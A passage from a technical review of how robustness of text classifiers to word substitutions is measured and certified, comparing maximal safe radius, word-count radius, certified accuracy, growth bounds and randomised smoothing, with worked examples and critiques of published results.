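The objection is weaker for other tasks. If "won" becomes "lost" in a match report, the topic is still sport, so a topic classifier should keep its label. The objection also doesn't affect a certificate if its ball contains no word that should change the label.

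Counter-fitting, the method that Mrkšić and colleagues introduced, moves existing word vectors to separate opposites. It measures the distance d between two words as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so d is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles. It then adjusts the vectors in small steps to reduce the sum of three penalties:

- Each pair of antonyms adds 1 − d until the two vectors are at right angles.
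- Each pair of synonyms adds d, which reaches zero only when the vectors point in the same direction.
- Each pair of words that started within 0.2 of each other adds any increase in their distance, which preserves most of the original neighbourhoods.

If "expensive" and "inexpensive" start 0.3 apart, for example, the pair adds a penalty of 0.7. The procedure takes less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

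Mrkšić and colleagues tested the vectors on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. Counter-fitting raised the rank correlation between GloVe distances and the human ratings from 0.41 to 0.58. That is still well below 0.78, the average correlation between an individual annotator's ratings and the overall ranking. With another set of vectors, they examined 17 pairs that the original distances had ranked very badly. Counter-fitting fixed eight, including "sunrise" and "sunset", but not "bride" and "groom".

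Counter-fitting is limited partly by the supply of known antonyms. The source dictionaries gave 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, so at most about a third of the words appear in a pair. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) adds that counter-fitting moves the two words of a pair without considering how they relate to other words.

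Another limit is that counter-fitting compares word vectors by angle, while the radius uses the L2 or L-infinity norm. The vectors (0.1, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.8) point in the same direction, so counter-fitting treats them as perfect synonyms, but their L2 distance is 0.67.

Which words count as opposites also depends on the task, so no single distance can suit every classifier. For a restaurant search system, Mrkšić and colleagues treated "Chinese" and "Indian" as antonyms, because confusing them would produce the wrong search.

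### Points that are not words

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska object that the radius also depends on vectors that represent no word. A network that keeps its label throughout a ball also keeps it for every real text inside, but a network could label every real text correctly and still have a tiny radius if its label changes at nearby points that represent no text. A verifier could use a region that bends around those points, but La Malfa and Kwiatkowska note that such shapes take too much computation to use in practice.

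The radius is still sound under this objection, but it is overcautious. The extra caution is somewhat useful if the vocabulary may grow, since a new word's vector could fall on one of those points.

### The same classifier in different coordinates

A more basic problem is that we can change the radius without changing how the network labels any text. If we apply an invertible linear map to every word vector and build its inverse into the network's first layer, the two cancel. Every text gets the same scores as before, but the distances between words change.

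In the two-coordinate example, we can halve the first coordinate of every word and double the weight that multiplies it.

| | Original coordinates | First coordinate halved |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of "art" | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.5) |
| Vector of "graffiti" | (0.5, 0.9) | (0.25, 0.9) |
| Margin | 0.6 − ReLU(2a + b − 0.5) | 0.6 − ReLU(4a + b − 0.5) |
| L-infinity distance between the words | 0.4 | 0.4 |
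| L-infinity radius at "art" | 0.067 | 0.04 |

The radius shrinks while the distance from "art" to "graffiti" stays the same, so this is more than a change of units. It also affects which words the ball covers. A word at (0.2, 0.55) in the original coordinates is 0.05 from "art", so it lies inside the first ball. In the new coordinates it is still 0.05 from "art" but lies outside the smaller ball.

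The map works for any network whose first step takes weighted sums over all the coordinates of a word's vector, such as an LSTM or Kim's convolutional design. In La Malfa and colleagues' convolutional network, the first-layer filters cover only three coordinates at a time, so a general map would need an extra linear layer before them.

The choice of coordinates is arbitrary for many popular embeddings too. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) explains that GloVe and word2vec learn one set of vectors for words and another for contexts. The training objective depends only on the products of the two sets. Applying any invertible linear map to the word vectors and its inverse to the context vectors therefore leaves the fit to the training text unchanged. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) gives the same result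 for the probabilistic version of word2vec.

In practice, training settles on one solution, and details of the procedure can influence which. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple linear models and found that the similarities between learned vectors were arbitrary in some and depended on the form of regularisation in others. (Regularisation is a penalty that keeps the learned numbers small.)

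Cain (2026) measured the effect of such maps inside two small image classifiers in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. Cain transformed a hidden layer and compensated for the change in the next layer. Every prediction stayed the same, but each image kept, on average, only about eight of its ten nearest neighbours. The experiment used angles between hidden vectors, not distances between words, but the algebra is the same.

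### What scaling each axis repairs

La Malfa and colleagues scale each coordinate of the embedding to run from 0 to 1, which undoes any stretching of single axes. If we halve the first coordinate of every word, rescaling restores the original values.

Scaling the axes does not undo maps that mix coordinates. If some words in the example lie at the four corners of the unit square and we replace the first coordinate a with (a + b)/2, both axes still run from 0 to 1, so scaling changes nothing. The margin becomes 0.6 − ReLU(4a′ − b − 0.5), where a′ is the new first coordinate, and the L-infinity radius at "art" is again 0.04 instead of 0.067. A linear map of 50-dimensional vectors has 2,500 free parameters, and scaling sets only 50 of them.

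Scaling also makes the radius depend on extreme words. If we added a rare word with a second coordinate of 2 to the vocabulary, rescaling would halve that coordinate for every other word. With the first layer adjusted to match, every existing text would keep its score, but the radius at "art" would fall from 0.067 to 0.05.

A stronger remedy is whitening, which transforms the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. Any two whitened versions of the same embedding differ only by a rotation or reflection, so they have the same L2 distances, but their L-infinity distances can differ. If two words differ by (0.3, 0.3), their L-infinity distance is 0.3, but rotating the vectors by 45 degrees increases it to 0.42. Carrington and colleagues use a similar constraint on the word vectors, and show that further constraints on the context vectors make the solution unique. They add that this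 choice is mathematically natural but not necessarily the best for judging word similarity.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the arbitrariness comes from training objectives that leave the angles between vectors unconstrained. If training keeps every vector at length 1, single axes can no longer be stretched freely. The vectors then lie on a sphere, where L2 distance and angle rank neighbours in the same order. Scaling each axis to the range 0 to 1 afterwards would generally move the vectors off that sphere.

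A certificate is still valid, because a ball that is safe in one embedding contains only safe words, even if the distances between those words differ in another embedding. We could certify the same classifier in several embeddings and accept any substitution that at least one certificate covers. But if one classifier has a radius of 0.067 in one embedding and another classifier has a radius of 0.04 in a different embedding, we can't conclude from these radii that the first is more robust.

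### Negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm

Word substitution covers only a small part of what people do with language. A network may give "the movie was good" and "the film was nice" the same label, but this doesn't show how it will label "an enjoyable thriller". La Malfa and Kwiatkowska therefore tested whether networks trained to be robust in the usual sense also handle more complex sentences.

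They trained small networks on SST reviews with interval bounds, so that the predicted label would stay the same within L-infinity balls of size 0.001 or 0.01. They then generated test sentences by filling in the brackets of templates such as "This [category] movie is not [very] [bad]" with different words. The table shows the average accuracy of 20 networks of each kind. In a fully connected network, each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer.

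| Test | Network | Ordinary training | Bounds, 0.001 | Bounds, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | fully connected | 40.3% | 38.5% | 42.5% |
| Negation | convolutional | 37.5% | 49.5% | 47.2% |
| Mixed sentiment | fully connected | 47.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |
| Mixed sentiment | convolutional | 47.6% | 54.0% | 44.9% |
| Sarcasm | fully connected | 51.4% | 43.3% | 44.1% |
| Sarcasm | convolutional | 48.0% | 63.5% | 16.5% |

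On negation, the robust convolutional networks were 10 to 12 points more accurate than the ordinary ones, a statistically significant gain, but they still only reached about the level of random guessing between two labels. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's summary, that the robust networks are comparable to the ordinary ones or worse, is too negative for this case. On sentences from an existing collection, the gain was smaller with the 0.001 bounds (from 45.5% to 50.8%) and disappeared with the 0.01 bounds.

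The rise to 63.5% on sarcasm is less reliable, because the standard deviation between networks was almost 40 points. Both published sarcasm templates are negative reviews. If the rest are too, a network that tends to predict one label could score very high or very low without recognising sarcasm.

Fully connected networks had the clearest losses. Their accuracy fell by about 18 points on mixed sentiment in the templates, and from 71.3% to between 52% and 56% on sarcasm in the existing collection.

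These results show that training a network to withstand small changes in word vectors does not teach it to handle negation or sarcasm. Inserting "not" adds a word instead of replacing one, so the results do not show that the radius fails to measure robustness to word substitution.

### Semantic robustness

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose a different measure, semantic robustness, which tests whether a network stays accurate when a text changes according to a linguistic rule. A rule takes a text and produces a set of new texts that still make sense for the task. For example, the negation rule turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good" or "it is false that the movie is good". The correct label may change, in which case the network's label should change too.

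Let p be the network's usual accuracy and p′ its average accuracy on the new texts. The network is semantically robust for that rule, with tolerance τ, if

p′ ≥ p − τ

BERT reached 90% accuracy on ordinary SST reviews, 79.3% on the negation templates, 69.7% on mixed sentiment and about 84.5% on sarcasm. It is therefore semantically robust for negation only if we tolerate a drop in accuracy of at least 0.107. The four small network designs had similar accuracy on ordinary reviews, but with ordinary training none averaged more than 56% on any of the three tests. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that BERT's advantage comes mainly from its pretraining on large amounts of text.

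Adding examples of a phenomenon to the training data helped some small networks. On negation, it raised the accuracy of LSTMs from 47.7% to 63.9% and that of networks with attention from 47.9% to 59.5%. On sarcasm, it raised the accuracy of the attention networks from 52.4% to 62.4% but lowered that of the LSTMs from 55.8% to 48.1%.

Semantic robustness avoids the problems with vectors because it uses only real texts and correct labels. Unlike the maximal safe radius, it provides no guarantee, because it is an average over examples that someone has to write or generate. A network can score well and still fail on a particular sentence. A high score on templates may also reflect that the network has learned a few sentence patterns.

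### The embedding gap

Casadio and colleagues still use proofs, but over different regions of vectors. They call the mismatch between a region and the sentences it should represent the "embedding gap". Most points in a region correspond to no sentence, and some sentences in it may have the wrong meaning.

They used a transformer to turn each sentence into a single vector, called a sentence embedding, and then verified a small ReLU network that classified those vectors. One dataset, R-U-A-Robot, contains questions such as "Are you a robot?", which a chatbot should recognise so that it can disclose that it isn't human. The other contains medical questions.

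The plain regions were L-infinity balls of a fixed size around each sentence. To build the alternative regions, Casadio and colleagues changed each sentence in several ways, for example by deleting a word or rewriting it with a program called Polyjuice. They embedded all the versions, rotated the axes to make the boxes tighter, and drew the smallest box that contained every version.

They compared the regions on two measures. Verifiability is the share of regions for which a verifier proves that every point gets the correct label. Generalisability is the share of newly generated sentence variants whose vectors fall inside the regions. ERAN is a fast, incomplete verifier, and Marabou is a complete one that grew out of Reluplex.

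| Dataset | Region | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | New variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | ball, 0.005 | 88.7% | not reported | 2.0% |
| R-U-A-Robot | ball, 0.05 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 38.5% |
| R-U-A-Robot | box from word changes | 1.8% | 11.7% | 47.7% |
| Medical | ball, 0.005 | 97.9% | not reported | 0.1% |
| Medical | ball, 0.05 | 5.0% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Medical | box from Polyjuice | 50.1% | 61.6% | 28.7% |

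The small balls are easy to verify but contain almost no variants, only 10 of 11,209 on the medical data. The larger balls contain many more, but the verifiers can rarely prove those balls safe.

The boxes do better on both measures, even though they are larger. The R-U-A-Robot boxes have about 1.3 times the average volume of the larger balls, and the Polyjuice boxes have about 200 times. All else being equal, a larger region is harder to verify, so the gain must come from the boxes' shape, which extends farthest in the directions in which the sentences vary.

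The last column makes the boxes look better than they are. It includes variants inside boxes that no verifier could prove safe. The new variants also come from the same sentences and kinds of changes as the boxes, so we would expect many of them to fall inside.

Casadio and colleagues raised verifiability further by training the network on the most harmful points they could find inside the boxes. The share of boxes that Marabou verified rose from 11.7% to 45.1% for word changes on R-U-A-Robot and from 61.6% to 82.2% for Polyjuice on the medical data. Adding the changed sentences to the training data instead lowered verifiability in most cases.

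A later experiment used boxes built from typing errors, word changes and a chatbot's rewordings, and seems to have counted only the variants inside verified boxes. For the best networks, the count was 21.7% of the variants on R-U-A-Robot and 70.6% on the medical data.

These boxes are reliable only to the extent that the sentences used to build them keep the correct label. Two people checked 290 pairs of original and changed sentences. They judged that simple rule-based changes kept the label in 85 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset and the judge, but that the chatbot's rewordings, such as "Baldness is upon thee!" for "Hair loss!", kept it in only 70 to 88%. The two judges often disagreed about which sentences had kept their label.

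Casadio and colleagues also looked for sentences of the wrong class inside the boxes. In the worst case they found some in 3 of 3,400 boxes, or 0.09%, and none in the medical boxes. The count differs between networks that share the same boxes, so it probably covers only verified boxes. About 744 boxes were verified in that case, which would make the rate about 0.4%. For example, "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?", fell inside a verified box for questions about being a robot. The search covered only generated variants of sentences in the dataset, so the boxes may contain other sentences of the wrong class.

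## How else can robustness to word substitution be measured?

The maximal safe radius covers every vector near a text, including the many that don't represent any word. Other measures avoid those vectors by counting changed words or by checking synonym sets, which are finite lists of allowed replacements for a word. The table compares three of these measures with the radius.

| Measure | What a proof guarantees | Substitutions covered | Main cost |
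|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal safe radius | the network keeps its label throughout a ball | every word whose vector lies in the ball | bounding every unit of the network |
| Word-count radius | the label survives any smaller number of changes | synonym sets, at eligible positions | running the network on every combination |
| Certified accuracy | at least this share of test texts is correctly labelled and safe | every combination from the synonym sets | special training, then bounding every unit |
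| Randomised smoothing | a vote over many altered texts keeps its result, with high probability | synonym sets, or any change to a few words | hundreds or thousands of runs per text |

### The number of words that must change

The word-count radius is the smallest number of permitted substitutions that changes the label. As long as the synonym sets stay the same, it does not depend on the coordinates of the embedding. Sun and Ruan (2023), in *TextVerifier*, present a program that finds it by testing all single substitutions, then all pairs, and so on:

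1. Drop the words that carry little meaning. The remaining positions are eligible for substitution.
2. Give each eligible word a synonym set, taken from its nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors.
3. Run the classifier on every text with exactly p substitutions, starting with p = 1. If any text gets a wrong label, stop.
4. Otherwise, rank the substitutions by how much they lower the confidence in the correct label. Apply them one after another, the most harmful first, until the label changes.
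5. Restore as many of the original words as possible without restoring the label. The number of words still changed is an upper bound.
6. Increase p by one and return to step 3.

For one Yelp review and a convolutional network, every single-word substitution was safe, and the first upper bound was nine words. The program then found that every two-word substitution was also safe, but that a three-word substitution failed. If we stop the program early, its current bounds are still valid.

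The program needs only the classifier's outputs, so Sun and Ruan could apply it to BERT, which has 110 million parameters. To keep the number of combinations manageable, they limited texts to 50 or 100 words and synonym sets to 20 or 50 words, depending on the dataset.

On MR, a set of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the first round gave an average upper bound of 1.57 words for BERT. Six existing attacks averaged between 2.23 and 3.39 words. Each average includes only the texts that the method broke, so the averages may cover different texts.

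Sun and Ruan also ran the program on about 900 MR reviews that BERT labelled correctly. With at most two substitutions, the bounds met for over 850 reviews. The bounds meet when the program finds a failure, so the program's success here means that BERT did poorly. One or two substitutions were enough to change its label in roughly 94% of the reviews.

However, some of the substitutions are poor synonyms. BERT's label for "An hour and a half of joyful solo performance" changed from positive to negative when "happier" replaced "joyful". In another review, the program replaced "could lead" with "gotten lead". The guarantee also covers only the chosen synonym sets and eligible positions. Even if a text has a word-count radius of three, a single substitution may still change its label if the new word is not in the synonym set.

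### Off by one

When distances are whole numbers, the largest safe ball and the nearest failure differ by one. If the nearest failure is three words away, every change of up to two words is safe, so the largest safe whole number is two. (If we allowed fractional sizes, the supremum would still be three, because a ball of size 2.9 contains the same texts as a ball of size 2.)

Sun and Ruan define the radius in both ways, but their program reports the nearest failure. When it first finds a failure with p words changed, it sets both bounds to p. A lower bound of 1 therefore means that every one-word substitution is safe while the program is still running, but that some one-word substitution is unsafe once it has found a failure.

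The program reports a radius of three for the Yelp review above. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* counts safe substitutions, so it would give the same review a radius of two.

If no combination of substitutions changes a text's label, Sun and Ruan's convergence proof sets the radius to the number of eligible positions. A radius of five for a text with five eligible words can therefore mean either that substituting all five changes the label or that no combination of substitutions does.

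### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of texts in a test set that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no combination of substitutions from the synonym sets changes the label. Each text either passes or fails, so the measure doesn't show how close a failing text came to passing.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, distinguish it from three similar measures. Their example is the sentence "you 've seen them a million times .", with up to three typing errors that replace a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. There are 2,951 possible versions. The sentence counts towards

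- nominal accuracy if the original gets the correct label;
- adversarial accuracy if the most harmful version that a search finds also gets the correct label;
- oracle accuracy if all 2,951 versions get the correct label;
- verified accuracy if bounds on the network prove that they all do.

For the same classifier, texts and permitted changes, each of these figures is no higher than the one before it. Accuracy under attack can therefore overstate robustness, and verified accuracy can understate it.

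Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, applied the idea to synonyms. They allowed each word to be replaced by up to eight of its neighbours in a set of counter-fitted word vectors, and used a language model to remove replacements that made the text much less likely. The median IMDB review still had 10³¹ variants. To cover every variant, the researchers drew the smallest box around the vectors in each synonym set and passed the boxes through the network with interval bounds.

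They also trained the networks to reduce the worst loss that these bounds allow. An extra trainable layer rearranged the word vectors so that the boxes fitted the synonym sets more closely. These networks were 75% accurate under attack on IMDB, compared with 8% after ordinary training and 35% after training on randomly altered texts. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives 12% and 41% for the last two. Because the 75% was measured under attack, the share of reviews proved safe cannot be higher.

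A box around all the synonym sets is too large if only a few words may change, because it also contains texts in which every word has changed. Huang and colleagues used a tighter region. Suppose a text has two words, each represented by one coordinate at 0, and each word has one synonym at 1. If only one word may change, the possible texts are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The box around these points includes (1, 1), but the triangle with these points as corners does not. If the margin at (a, b) is 1.5 − a − b, it falls to −0.5 in the box but never below 0.5 in the triangle, so only checking the triangle proves the text safe. For up to δ substitutions, they stretched the triangle away from the original text by a factor of δ.

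*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds loosen too quickly with depth to certify BERT. Its own method reached a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp.

### Growth bound matrices

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit how strongly each output can respond to each input. A growth bound matrix M has one row per output and one column per input coordinate. The entry M_ij is at least as large as the slope of output i in the direction of input j, in absolute value, anywhere in the allowed region. If the inputs change by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, output i changes by at most

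M_i1 |δ₁| + M_i2 |δ₂| + ...

In the two-coordinate "art" example, the margin is 0.6 − ReLU(2a + b − 0.5), which equals 0.2 at "art". The growth bounds are 2 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second. A synonym that differs from "art" only by 0.15 in the second coordinate can therefore lower the margin by at most 0.15, so it is safe. A single Lipschitz constant for the L-infinity norm would have to be 3, which allows a drop of 0.45. That is more than the margin, so this bound cannot certify the synonym as safe.

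The correct Lipschitz constant for the L-infinity norm is the largest sum of the entries in any row of the matrix. Bouri and Saoud also state, incorrectly, that the largest entry is a Lipschitz constant for this norm. In this example the largest entry is 2, which would give a safe radius of 0.2/2 = 0.1, but the true radius is 0.067.

Training adds the sum of all the entries to the loss, so the network learns to respond less strongly to its inputs. This is much faster than training with interval bounds. One pass through the IMDB data took 25 seconds for an LSTM that reads in both directions, compared with almost five minutes with interval bounds. The table shows the accuracy of convolutional networks on IMDB. PWWS, GA and PSO are attacks that search for harmful synonyms.

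| Training | No attack | PWWS | GA | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% | 76.0% | 75.9% |
| Growth bounds | 90.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |

Growth bounds made the network about as robust to the first two attacks as interval bounds did, without the loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews. However, Bouri and Saoud call the 84.3% "certified robust accuracy", although it is the accuracy under a single attack. PWWS lowered the same network's accuracy to 76.3%, and an untested attack might lower it further.

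The matrices also cover only part of the classifier. For the LSTM, they bound only the last step in each direction, so they don't limit how much the effect of changing an earlier word can grow over later steps. Proving a text safe would require combining such bounds over all steps and the final layer.

### Adding curvature

Bouri and colleagues extended the method in 2026 by also bounding the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slopes change. Their bound on the change in an output adds a curvature term to the sum above. But that sum is already a valid bound, because the growth bounds hold everywhere in the region. The curvature term is never negative, so adding it can't make the bound tighter.

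For example, the function x² has a slope of at most 2 between −1 and 1, and its second derivative is 2. If x moves from 0 to 0.1, the function changes by 0.01. The growth bound alone allows a change of 0.2, and the combined formula allows 0.21. Curvature would help if the formula used the actual slope at the starting point, which is zero, instead of the largest slope. The limit would then be exactly 0.01.

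Penalising curvature could still make a network more robust, and Bouri and colleagues report gains of up to 23.4 percentage points over growth bounds alone. These gains seem to come from a change in how accuracy under attack is measured. Bouri and colleagues measure it only on texts that the network labels correctly before the attack, while the older results appear to include all sampled texts. Multiplying the new results by the accuracy without an attack makes them roughly comparable with the older ones. The table shows the adjusted results for the PSO attack.

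| Dataset and network | Growth bounds | With curvature, as published | With curvature, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 84.3% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 68.6% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

On this basis, the curvature penalty gives a lower result in all four cases, as it does for the other two attacks. This is partly because the penalty reduced accuracy on unaltered texts, for example from 72.8% to 63.3% for the convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers.

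### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. It makes many random changes to a text, runs the original classifier on each version, and returns the most common label. Changing one word of the input affects only some of these versions, so the most common label is guaranteed to stay the same if its majority is large enough. This guarantee applies only to the vote, and a single run of the original classifier may still give a different label. The guarantee also holds only with high probability, because the vote shares are estimated from a sample.

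*SAFER* (2020) applied this approach to random synonym substitutions and reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB with BERT. But Bouri and Saoud, comparing defences for BERT on IMDB, listed SAFER's accuracy as only 9.5% under TextFooler, another synonym attack. The two figures are compatible if TextFooler used words outside SAFER's synonym sets, though differences in experimental settings may also have contributed to the gap.

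Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, adapted smoothing to large language models, in work first released in December 2025. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Ask a language model which words matter most, and keep only those.
2. Hide a random selection of the remaining words and replace them with synonyms from a dictionary and from nearby word vectors. Repeat this to make 1,000 versions.
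3. Group the versions by meaning and keep only the largest group.
4. Have the language model label each version, and take the most common label.
5. Calculate how many words could change without changing the result of the vote.

Step 5 relies on counting. Suppose the shortened text has ten words and each version leaves three of them visible. If an attacker changes one word, that word is visible in 30% of the versions and hidden in the other 70%, where the language model should receive the same text as before. The winning label's share can therefore fall by at most 0.3. With two classes, a share above 0.8 guarantees that the label still wins.

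In general, if n is the length of the shortened text, s the number of visible words and d the number of changed words, at least one changed word is visible with probability

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Wang and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor γ between 0 and 1, because changing a visible word doesn't always change the label. A smaller γ gives a larger radius.

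The table shows the average number of words that could change according to this calculation, with ChatGPT-3.5 as the language model. SST-2 is a two-class version of SST, and GSM8K contains mathematical word problems.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK (hides words without replacing them) | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise (a language model fills the gaps) | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
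| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT was also about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise, mainly because it doesn't use a language model to choose the replacements. Its average of 1.58 on SST-2 is the number of words that can change without affecting the vote, whereas TextVerifier's similar figure of 1.57 on MR is a number of changes that was enough to change BERT's prediction.

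There are several reasons to treat CluCERT's radii as estimates:

- **The value of γ is a guess.** Wang and colleagues set it to roughly the winning label's share of the vote, based on an assumption of independence. In the ten-word example, a share of 0.78 is too low to certify one change if γ is 1, because 0.78 − 0.3 = 0.48. With γ = 0.78, the result is about 0.55 and the text passes.
- **The replacements depend on the hidden words.** The proof requires two texts to produce the same version whenever all their differences are hidden. But if the hidden word is "art" in one text and "graffiti" in the other, the synonyms that replace it will usually differ.
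- **Grouping changes the vote.** The proof covers a random sample of all versions, while the published radii use only the largest group. Wang and colleagues don't prove that the vote within this group is equally stable.
- **The radius applies to the shortened text.** A change to the full text could affect which words the language model keeps in the first step.

The first three problems could make the reported radius too large even for the shortened text. RanMASK avoids the second and third because it leaves the hidden words blank.

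### A tiny radius and complete synonym safety

A text can have a tiny maximal safe radius and still be safe against every combination of synonyms. An example is the two-word review "good film" with a two-coordinate embedding.

| Position | Word | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| First | good | (0.5, 0.5) |
| First | nice | (0.6, 0.5) |
| First | great | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Second | film | (0.2, 0.5) |
| Second | movie | (0.3, 0.5) |
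| Second | picture | (0.1, 0.7) |

Suppose the classifier adds the second coordinates of the two words, and the margin for "positive" is this sum minus 0.99. The margin for "good film" is 0.01. Lowering both second coordinates by slightly more than 0.005 changes the label, so the L-infinity radius is 0.005. No other word in the table is that close to "good" or "film".

The synonym sets allow nine texts, including the original. The second coordinate is at least 0.5 for every word in the table, so the margin never falls below 0.01 and the classifier labels all nine texts positive. Interval bounds are enough to prove this, so the review would count towards certified accuracy.
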